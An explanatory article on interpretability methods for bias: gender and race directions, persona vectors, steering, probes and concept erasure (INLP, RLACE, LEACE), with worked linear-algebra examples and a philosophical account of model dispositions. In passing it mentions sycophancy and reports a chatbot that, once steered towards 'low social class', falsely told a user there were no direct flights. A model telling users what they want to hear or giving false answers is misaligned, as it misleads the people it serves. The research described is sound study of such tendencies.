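# Bias directions, concept erasure and persona vectors as evidence about what language models are disposed to do

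## What is a direction inside a language model, and what is a disposition?

Bias directions, concept erasure and persona vectors belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network while it runs. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it produces an answer, and these numbers vary in regular ways with the text's content. If a model processes many résumés with men's names and many with women's names, the two sets of numbers will differ on average. The line from one average to the other is a direction. It is called a bias direction if it tracks an attribute such as gender or race, and a persona vector if it tracks a character trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Concept erasure means altering the numbers so that simple classifiers can no longer detect the attribute in them.

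Researchers can also change the numbers inside a model while it is running and see how its answers change. This is useful because companies already screen job applicants with language models, and developers want to catch bad behaviour before release. An edit that changes an answer may expose a tendency the model already had. But it may show only that the model contains certain information, or that someone with access to its internals can push it into behaviour it would not otherwise produce. Telling these possibilities apart requires some linear algebra and philosophy.

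### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the steps with the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "sat" contains no information about "cat". The vectors then pass through many layers, and in each one an attention component brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current token. The vector for "sat" can then encode that "cat" came just before it. A small network then transforms each vector further. The model uses the final vector to compute probabilities for "mat", "banana", "aardvark" and every other possible next token.

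An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. Activations are temporary and change with every prompt, while the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual account of how layers pass information along. Each layer takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit halfway through a model can still affect the answer at the end.

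Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate this whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. No individual coordinate is special, then, and none need mean anything by itself. A concept may lie along a slanted line that mixes thousands of coordinates, so researchers look for directions.

### Why a concept may correspond to a direction

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in a model's word vectors "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male words to female ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace how such observations grew into the hypothesis of their title: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model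 Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version. Give each concept in the text its own vector c, and the activation h is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares each direction to a slider. An activation sets thousands of these sliders at once, some high and some low.

Researchers have not settled why training produces this arrangement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions two possible reasons. Networks consist largely of affine operations (multiply by a matrix, add a constant), which can handle directions with little distortion. Models also repeatedly rescale their activations between layers, and information in a vector's direction survives rescaling better than information in its length.

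The hypothesis does not hold for every feature. Some models place the days of the week on a circle, and the same work concludes that it is almost certainly false that all features are linear. The word-vector evidence also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. The hypothesis therefore needs to be checked for each particular model, layer, feature and body of text.

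### Reading a direction

Let h be an activation and u a direction, which is a vector of length one. The projection of h on u is the dot product h · u, computed by multiplying the matching coordinates of h and u and adding the results. This number is how far h lies along u.

The standard way to find a direction, according to Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, is the difference in means. One collects activations on two contrasting groups of inputs, averages each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

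u = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages and the bars denote length. For example, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They subtracted one set's average activation from the other's to get a direction for expertise, then projected a new prompt's activation onto that direction to get an expertise score.

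Researchers can also find a direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define the direction. It may differ from the difference in means, because the weights can depend on how the activations spread around their averages as well as on the averages themselves.

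A probe's accuracy depends on what researchers train it to distinguish. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were right only 62–75% of the time when researchers first trained them to tell black discs from white ones, but 99% of the time when trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The activations did contain the state of the board, but in terms of current player and opponent rather than black and white. Even an accurate probe does not always give researchers a way to edit the model. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) cautions that a classifier may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

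### Changing a direction

Three edits recur in this research. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αu

The researcher chooses the number α, positive to push towards the concept and negative to push away from it. Some researchers, including Fuentes and Mueller, add the raw difference between the averages without first scaling it to length one, so values of α can't be compared directly across papers.

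Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, which sets the projection to zero:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks credit to Marshall and colleagues, sets the projection to a chosen value b instead:

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

When b = 0, this is ablation. Karvonen and Marks set b to the midpoint between the two groups, (μ₁ · u + μ₂ · u) / 2.

An example with two coordinates shows how ablation, midpoint editing and steering differ. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for résumés from group A and (1, 1) for résumés from group B. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is u = (1, 0), and the projection of any activation is its first coordinate. A résumé with the activation (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is slightly on group A's side of the midpoint, 2. Ablation sets the projection to 0, giving (0, 4). Midpoint editing sets it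 to 2, giving (2, 4). Steering with α = 2 adds 2 to it, giving (4.5, 4). All three edits leave the second coordinate, which might represent years of experience, at 4.

The group averages have projections of 3 and 1. Ablation moves the résumé to 0, a more extreme group B value than the average group B résumé has, even though the edit sounds like deleting the information about group membership. Zero is only the origin of the coordinate system and is not guaranteed to be neutral between the groups, so midpoint editing is the cautious choice. In preliminary trials, Karvonen and Marks found that ablating race and gender directions worked for two open models, Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but damaged the newer Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

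Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so résumés from A and B stay exactly as far apart as before. Ablation and midpoint editing remove the difference along u by giving every résumé the same projection. They are therefore better suited to making a model treat two groups alike, while steering is useful for testing the effect of more or less of a trait.

In the same toy case, a probe's direction may not match the difference in means. If both coordinates vary equally within each group, with a correlation of 0.5, a résumé with a high second coordinate tends to have a high first one too. The best linear classifier then subtracts some of the second coordinate to cancel this shared variation, which tilts its direction from (1, 0) to about (0.89, −0.45).

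### What a disposition is

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simplest analysis of them, on which an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Some of the standard counterexamples to this analysis also fit language models. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive the blow, though most people would still call it fragile. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near a person who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart on hearing the blow. A model that flatters users because a researcher has just added a sycophancy direction to its activations is like the dish, since the behavior comes from someone else's intervention. A prompt that tells a model to avoid bias may act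 like the packing material, preventing biased answers without removing the disposition to give them.

Manley and Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, replace the single "would" with a proportion. They say an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This account allows dispositions to come in degrees, and it suits models whose answers vary from prompt to prompt. The standing objection is that there are infinitely many possible cases and nobody knows how to compare proportions of them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by listing the cases, but the result then holds only for that list.

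A language model's disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances, without outside intervention. The circumstances include everything in the prompt, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the model. Editing the model's activations is an intervention. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and so makes a new model with its own dispositions.

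People who evaluate AI systems usually use "propensity" to mean much the same thing as "disposition", and distinguish it from capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes propensity as what a system tends to do and capability as what it can do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, also lists the two separately and includes discriminatory bias among the propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so its assignments are unfair or inefficient even though it could find better ones.

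Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also show how one might measure the strength of such a tendency. In their example, a system with a preference for red chooses between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. A slight preference is enough to make it wrongly choose the red pot if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference will do so if the blue pot holds $200.

Knowledge, in the thin sense that a model's activations carry some piece of information, is also easy to mistake for a disposition. A model that translates "the nurse said she was tired" into French has to represent the nurse's gender to get the adjective right, but it doesn't follow that the model will treat nurses unfairly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) likewise distinguish a model's internal representations from its dispositions to act. They concluded that language models have internal representations, but left open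 whether they have the robust dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

A model has the capacity for a behaviour if someone can get it to behave that way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts alone to move models up and down scales such as risk aversion. If a model takes risks under one prompt and avoids them under another, it has the capacity for both, and whether it is disposed to take risks has no answer until someone specifies which prompts count.

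### Three claims about a direction

When researchers report a direction for gender or sycophancy, they may be making any of three claims, here in order of rising strength:

1. A probe can read the concept from the model's activations.
2. Changing the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour.
3. The direction drives the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes.

Researchers already distinguish between reading information from a model's activations and changing its behaviour by editing them. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the difference with the Othello model. Its activations might record only the list of moves, while the probe computes the board using rules it learned in its own training. The probe would then succeed even though the model never computed the board. Researchers therefore edit the activations and check whether the model's next moves change to match.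 Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use, and count a representation as used if a specified edit produces the corresponding change in output. Passing this test supports a claim about changing the model's behaviour, but a claim about what the model does without intervention goes further.

In the résumé example with two coordinates, group A averages 3 on the first coordinate and group B averages 1. We also assume that no real résumé scores above 4 on the first coordinate. If the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate, a probe can still tell the groups apart fairly well from the first, but no edit along (1, 0) will change the answer. If the model instead rejects any résumé whose first coordinate exceeds 4, steering our résumé from 2.5 to 4.5 turns an acceptance into a rejection. An experimenter could truthfully report that the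 direction controls hiring decisions, yet no real applicant would lose an interview because of it. If the model accepts résumés that score above 2 on the first coordinate and rejects those below, the average applicant from group A gets an interview without any steering, and the average applicant from group B does not. Only this third model has a disposition to treat the groups differently.

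## How are gender and race directions found, and is there only one of each?

Researchers first found gender directions in word embeddings, which are older than chat models. A word embedding is a table that gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word, built from Google News articles. The vector arithmetic that links "king" to "queen" also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

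### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences point in different directions, whereas they would be parallel if gender were a single, consistent step. They vary because "man" can also be a verb or an exclamation, each pair has its own associations, and word counts from any finite body of text are noisy.

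They therefore combined the pairs by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Given the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀, each scaled to length one, it picks the unit vector g that makes this sum as large as possible:

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

The first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other, whereas ten random vectors show no such drop after the first component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this component as the gender direction, but acknowledged that gender might need more than one direction.

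The geometry matched popular stereotypes fairly well. Along the simpler line from "he" to "she", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro and skipper. An occupation's position on this line correlated at 0.51 with how many American crowd workers called it stereotypically male or female.

To remove the bias, the method subtracts the component along the gender direction g from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescales the vector to length one. This removes the gender component from "nurse" but not from "queen". A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

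### Stereotyped words still cluster

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, agreed that this procedure removes the gender direction perfectly from neutral words, but argued that some of the bias lies outside that direction. After the procedure, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to stereotypically female words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver".

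"Lipstick on a Pig" tested two debiased embeddings. One came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the other from Zhao and colleagues, who had trained theirs to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop it. In the first test, an algorithm without gender labels sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters. In the second, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted which gender 4,000 others had leaned towards before debiasing. The third test counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias.

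| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | Zhao and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

A little algebra shows why so much survives. The similarity of two words is their dot product, which splits into a part along g and a part at right angles to it:

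w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute projection of 0.08 on the gender direction g across 327 occupations. For two occupations with that projection, g contributes only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, so removing g hardly changes which words are neighbours. The contribution is much larger for some pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender, and called such links indirect bias.

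Some surviving links, however, come from a shared subject rather than a prejudice. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that "chemist" may count as male by its neighbours because it sits near other scientific words, which leaned male before debiasing. The neighbour test doesn't show whether words are close because they share a subject or a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg see the same practical danger either way, because a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions could still learn to give higher scores to the words that men tend to use. In their view, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

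### One direction or hundreds?

Researchers can remove more directions if one is not enough. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. They took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words in another embedding and compared ten directions learned this way with ten hand-picked ones. Each hand-picked direction was the difference between the two words in a pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

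A linear classifier began with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 80.7% with the hand-picked directions removed, 54.4% with the learned ones removed, and 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP (chance is 50%). Each round produces a direction at right angles to all earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace, many of them with no obvious meaning to a human reader.

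The starting figure of 100% is unsurprising, because Ravfogel and colleagues had labelled the words by their projection on the line from "he" to "she", and a linear classifier only had to find that line. The 80.7% is more informative, because removing the hand-picked set, which included the direction that had defined the labels, still left the two groups easy to tell apart. Words that lean male by this measure must therefore differ from words that lean female in other ways too.

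*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments but removed the difference in means between the two groups of words instead of a classifier's direction. A single removal lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) used optimisation to search for the best subspace to remove, and also found that one dimension was enough to remove linearly readable gender information.

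Both findings can be true, because the number of directions from which gender can be read differs from the number that must be removed to erase it. In the résumé example from the previous section, the averages of the two groups are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Suppose also that the groups are of equal size and that each coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The best linear classifier uses the direction (0.89, −0.45) and is right 88% of the time. If we remove that direction, the averages are still 0.89 apart along the perpendicular direction, and a new classifier is right 65% of the time. If we instead remove the direction of the difference in means, (1, 0), the averages coincide and accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

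INLP's rounds work the same way. Each removes part of the gap between the averages and leaves the rest for the next classifier to find. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that the classifiers in these experiments miss so much because their boundary depends mostly on the words at the edges of the two groups and little on the bulk of the words in the middle.

Extra rounds can also remove information unrelated to gender. In the résumé example, a second round would remove the only remaining dimension, and years of experience with it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in real embeddings. INLP had raised the agreement between the embedding and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of that improvement came from having fewer dimensions. When they instead removed the difference in means and then 34 random directions, agreement averaged 0.478.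 INLP's later directions are therefore poor evidence for hidden varieties of gender.

The one-direction result holds only for two groups, for linear classifiers and for the particular words averaged. The neighbour correlation for professions was 0.852 in the original embedding and was still 0.745 after the single removal and 0.734 after INLP, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies to both methods. A nonlinear classifier also did well after either method. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed two directions for male, female and neutral words, and in general n groups need n − 1. A study that sorts people into four racial categories should therefore expect up to three race directions even in the simplest case.

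### Directions for a chatbot's user

In a chat model, a token's activation depends on everything before it, so "the gender direction" is ambiguous. It might represent the gender of a word, of a person in the text, or of the user.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education level and social class from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now old. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which one of these attributes was specified for the user. They then appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probes on the activation at its last token. Accuracy on held-out conversations was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for class. They also tried a non-binary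 category but dropped it because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

Chen and colleagues also trained a set of probes at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These identified gender slightly less accurately, at 91%, but were better for steering, so even in one model the best gender direction depended on whether it was used to detect gender or to change behaviour. They steered the model towards "male" and then "female" on 30 questions and asked GPT-4 to tell the paired answers apart. GPT-4 succeeded on 93% of questions when they steered with these directions and on 80% when they used the more accurate ones.

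Steering could have odd effects. In one conversation about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after being steered towards low social class, it said there were no direct flights.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the probes' accuracy required a language model. A simple classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters in the same conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. All the probes that Chen and colleagues built for reading fell within this classifier's margin of error. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues came from GPT-3.5's writing style and not from the type of user. Since the text itself revealed the types of the role-played users, the probe scores don't show whether the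 chatbot forms a picture of its user. The steering results are separate evidence, since word counts can't explain why editing the activations changes an answer.

Probes are less accurate with real people. Chen and colleagues had 19 participants chat with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Some of the wrong guesses matched how the chatbot was treating the user. For example, one man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

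Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, ran a much larger test on tens of thousands of conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other details. They trained linear probes on two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In some later layers, the probes did slightly better than guessing. On F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, the best probes reached about 40 when choosing among all the groups. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, they reached about 70. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to state each user's attributes directly. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. A direction that looks almost perfect on role-played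 users may therefore work poorly on real ones.

### Gender in individual neurons

Some researchers look for gender in single neurons instead of directions. A neuron is one of the values that the small network inside each layer passes through a nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, these coordinates can't be rotated freely, unlike those of the residual stream, so an individual neuron may have a meaning of its own.

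*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) scored every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by how differently it responded to feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences. On the larger of the paper's two datasets, most of the selected neurons were in the first one to three layers. The paper then tested the models on rewriting sentences in a target gender with the neurons for the other two categories switched off.

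The share of feminine words in feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. These shifts are small, but two human raters found the target gender more often in the edited rewrites (99% and 94%) than in the unedited ones (85% and 87%). The neutral category was the least reliable, and in Llama, neutral wording became slightly rarer when only the neutral neurons stayed on.

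You et al. found different sets of neurons for different datasets and models, and acknowledge that some may not be exclusive to gender. Each sentence in the larger dataset contained a gendered term and a matching pronoun, so a neuron in the first layers could score highly just by responding to "she". Such a neuron tracks gendered wording and need not affect how a model judges a female applicant or answers a female user.

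### Names, topics and dialects

Researchers can only show a model text that signals gender or race, so the direction they find may represent the signal rather than gender or race itself. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on tweets with race labels, where the two groups were speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. A direction learned from such labels could represent dialect, in which case it would miss a Black applicant who writes in standard English.

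A subtler problem is that a probe trained to detect users' demographic group may instead detect what they talk about. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of real conversations and compared the models' answers. When two users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the differences were $1,677 and $1,681. Topic mattered far more than group, but the two are linked. Younger users talk about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations. A probe trained to detect young users could therefore score above chance by detecting job searches, and steering along its direction might then change salary recommendations without involving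 any representation of age.

Names raise the same problem for race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave small models made-up applicants whose race could be inferred only from their names. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace where swapping the activations of two inputs changes the output as swapping the applicants' races would. They found "race subspaces" in Gemma 2B, and editing these subspaces reduced the model's bias in admissions and hiring decisions. But changing the prompt's format could change the race representation, and they concluded that a universal one "remains elusive".

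A direction for race itself should still work when race is signaled differently, for example by explicit statements instead of names. Garg's analysis found this kind of transfer for directions that separate true from false statements. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording scored 49%, no better than chance. By that standard, the race subspaces in Gemma 2B were still partly tied to the prompts that produced them.

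## How do INLP and LEACE erase a concept?

Researchers can try to erase a concept such as gender or race from a model's activations once they have activations labelled by that concept. If a hiring model's answers stay the same afterwards, the model was probably not relying on the erased information. The difficulty is removing the concept and as little else as possible. Setting every activation to zero would remove the concept, but also everything else the model needs.

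INLP and LEACE both aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. If 60% of the résumés in a dataset come from women, the constant guess "woman" is right 60% of the time, and a linear classifier should do no better after erasure. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

### INLP: train, project, repeat

INLP stands for iterative nullspace projection. For a concept with two values, such as male and female, the procedure of Ravfogel and colleagues runs as follows:

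1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, and scale its weights to length one to get a direction, a₁.
2. Remove each activation's component along a₁, so that h becomes h − (h · a₁)a₁.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction, a₂, in the same way.
4. Continue until a newly trained classifier is no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

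The activations with no component along a₁ form the nullspace of the first classifier. Step 2 moves every activation to the nearest point in that nullspace, where the classifier's output is the same for all of them.

Later rounds do not undo earlier ones. A linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero learns by adding multiples of the activations it trains on. After step 2 none of these has a component along a₁, so the new weights can't acquire one, and a₂ is at right angles to a₁. After n rounds, the whole procedure amounts to a single projection:

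h′ = h − (h · a₁)a₁ − (h · a₂)a₂ − … − (h · aₙ)aₙ

Each round of INLP lowers the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they can vary) by one. A single round does little harm. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that it changes the distance between two activations by no more than the difference between their components along the removed direction. If that direction encodes gender, two words with equal components along it stay exactly as far apart as before.

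The lost dimensions add up over many rounds, and faster for concepts with many values, because the classifier has a separate set of weights for each value. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP to remove 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations. This removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

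A concept can also be guarded across a whole dataset but not within part of it. A classifier might fail to tell men from women across all biographies but succeed among those of nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession when they applied INLP.

### Why one round is not enough

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that one round of INLP on BERT's encodings of those biographies lowered a gender classifier's accuracy only from 99.32% to 98.98%, and that INLP needed about 100 rounds to lower it to the majority rate of 53.52%.

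So much survives because, as in the earlier résumé example, the classifier's direction differs from the difference in means. The same paper gives an exact result for classifiers fitted by least squares. Let d = μ₁ − μ₂ be the difference between the two averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how closely the coordinates vary together. INLP's first classifier then points along

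a = Σ⁻¹d

but removing d would have been enough to leave a least-squares classifier with nothing to use. The two directions agree if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, and they usually differ otherwise.

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that removing the direction such a classifier finds only guarantees that the next classifier will make at least one mistake.

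*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduced RLACE, which searches for a better direction. It trains a classifier to predict the concept while adjusting a projection to make the prediction as poor as possible. The user sets how many dimensions the projection can remove. Projections are hard to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so RLACE allows a direction to be partially removed during the search. Removing a single direction found this way lowered accuracy on the biographies to 52.48%. LEACE replaces the search with a formula and ran about a hundred times faster in tests by Belrose and colleagues.

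### Erasure means equal averages

The formula rests on a theorem. Belrose and colleagues proved that activations are linearly guarded for a concept if and only if every group has the same average activation. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. To see why for two groups, let the label z be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and let p be the first group's share of the data. For coordinate i,

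Cov(hᵢ, z) = p(1 − p)dᵢ

and this is zero for every coordinate only if the averages coincide.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A classifier pays a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, which means that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Now take any linear classifier, with score s(h) = v · h + c, and replace every activation in a group with the group's average. Because the score is linear, the score of the average activation is the average of the scores. Jensen's inequality then gives

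average loss ≥ p · L(s(μ₁), 1) + (1 − p) · L(s(μ₂), 0)

If μ₁ = μ₂, both scores on the right are equal, so the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss.

For the other half, suppose that the averages differ, and measure the loss by cross-entropy, as is usual when training classifiers. At the best constant guess, the weights v are all zero, and the slope of the average loss with respect to them is −p(1 − p)d. Moving the weights slightly towards d therefore lowers the loss, so some linear classifier does better than the best constant guess.

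This is why removing d alone was enough for Haghighatkhah and colleagues. It is also why k groups need at most k − 1 removals, since k averages can differ in at most k − 1 independent directions.

The guarantee covers a classifier's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose that nine members of group A have a value of −1 on some coordinate and the tenth has 9, while all ten members of group B have 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But the rule "below −0.5 means group A" is right for 19 of the 20 people. An employer who interviewed everyone above −0.5 would see all of group B and one person from group A. Equal averages ensure that every linear scoring rule gives both groups the same average score, but decisions based on a cut-off can still differ between the groups.

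Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised that outliers can mislead a method based on averages, so they proposed using the Tukey median instead. This is a central point that a few extreme values cannot move far, but it is too slow to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits satisfy the theorem. An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant, h′ = Ph + b, which turns the difference between the averages from d into Pd. It therefore achieves linear guardedness whenever Pd = 0. This condition fixes what the edit must destroy but leaves open where the activations end up. LEACE chooses the P and b that give the smallest mean squared distance between the old activations and the new ones:

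h′ = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average over all the activations, and W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and no two coordinates are correlated. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label. For two groups there is only one such direction, Wd. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of W⁻¹.)

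The formula first subtracts the overall average from the activation and whitens the difference. It then picks out the part that covaries with the label, reverses the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation. Because the formula works with h − μ, it leaves the overall average unchanged. This avoids the danger, described earlier for ablation, of pushing activations towards an arbitrary zero.

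For two groups, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [a · (h − μ) / (a · d)] d, where a = Σ⁻¹d

LEACE uses the classifier's direction a to measure how strongly an activation signals its group, then moves the activation along d, the direction of the difference in means. INLP with a least-squares classifier uses a for both steps, and removing the difference in means uses d for both.

### A worked example

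Take two equally common groups with average activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and suppose that the covariance matrix of all the activations together is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The difference in means is d = (2, 0), so the groups differ on average only in the first coordinate. The classifier's direction, Σ⁻¹d, is proportional to (2, −1). With these values, LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂).

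Here are the individual steps for one activation, (3, 2). The overall average is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. The whitening matrix is roughly [[0.79, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.79]] and turns (3, 2) into (1.94, 0.94). It also turns d into a vector along (0.97, −0.26), and the whitened activation's component along that line is (1.58, −0.42). Reversing the whitening turns this component into (2, 0). Subtracting it from (3, 2) leaves (1, 2), which matches the result of the short formula.

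The orthogonal alternative sets the first coordinate to zero, so (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The table compares the edits over the whole dataset, assuming INLP uses a least-squares classifier.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Distance between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Orthogonal removal of d | (0, x₂) | 2 | 0 |
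| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 0 |

One round of INLP changes the activations least but leaves the averages unequal, and the second round makes them equal only by removing all the information in the activations. LEACE and the orthogonal removal both achieve guardedness in one step, but LEACE changes the activations less. Its mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the orthogonal removal's is the average of x₁², which is 2.

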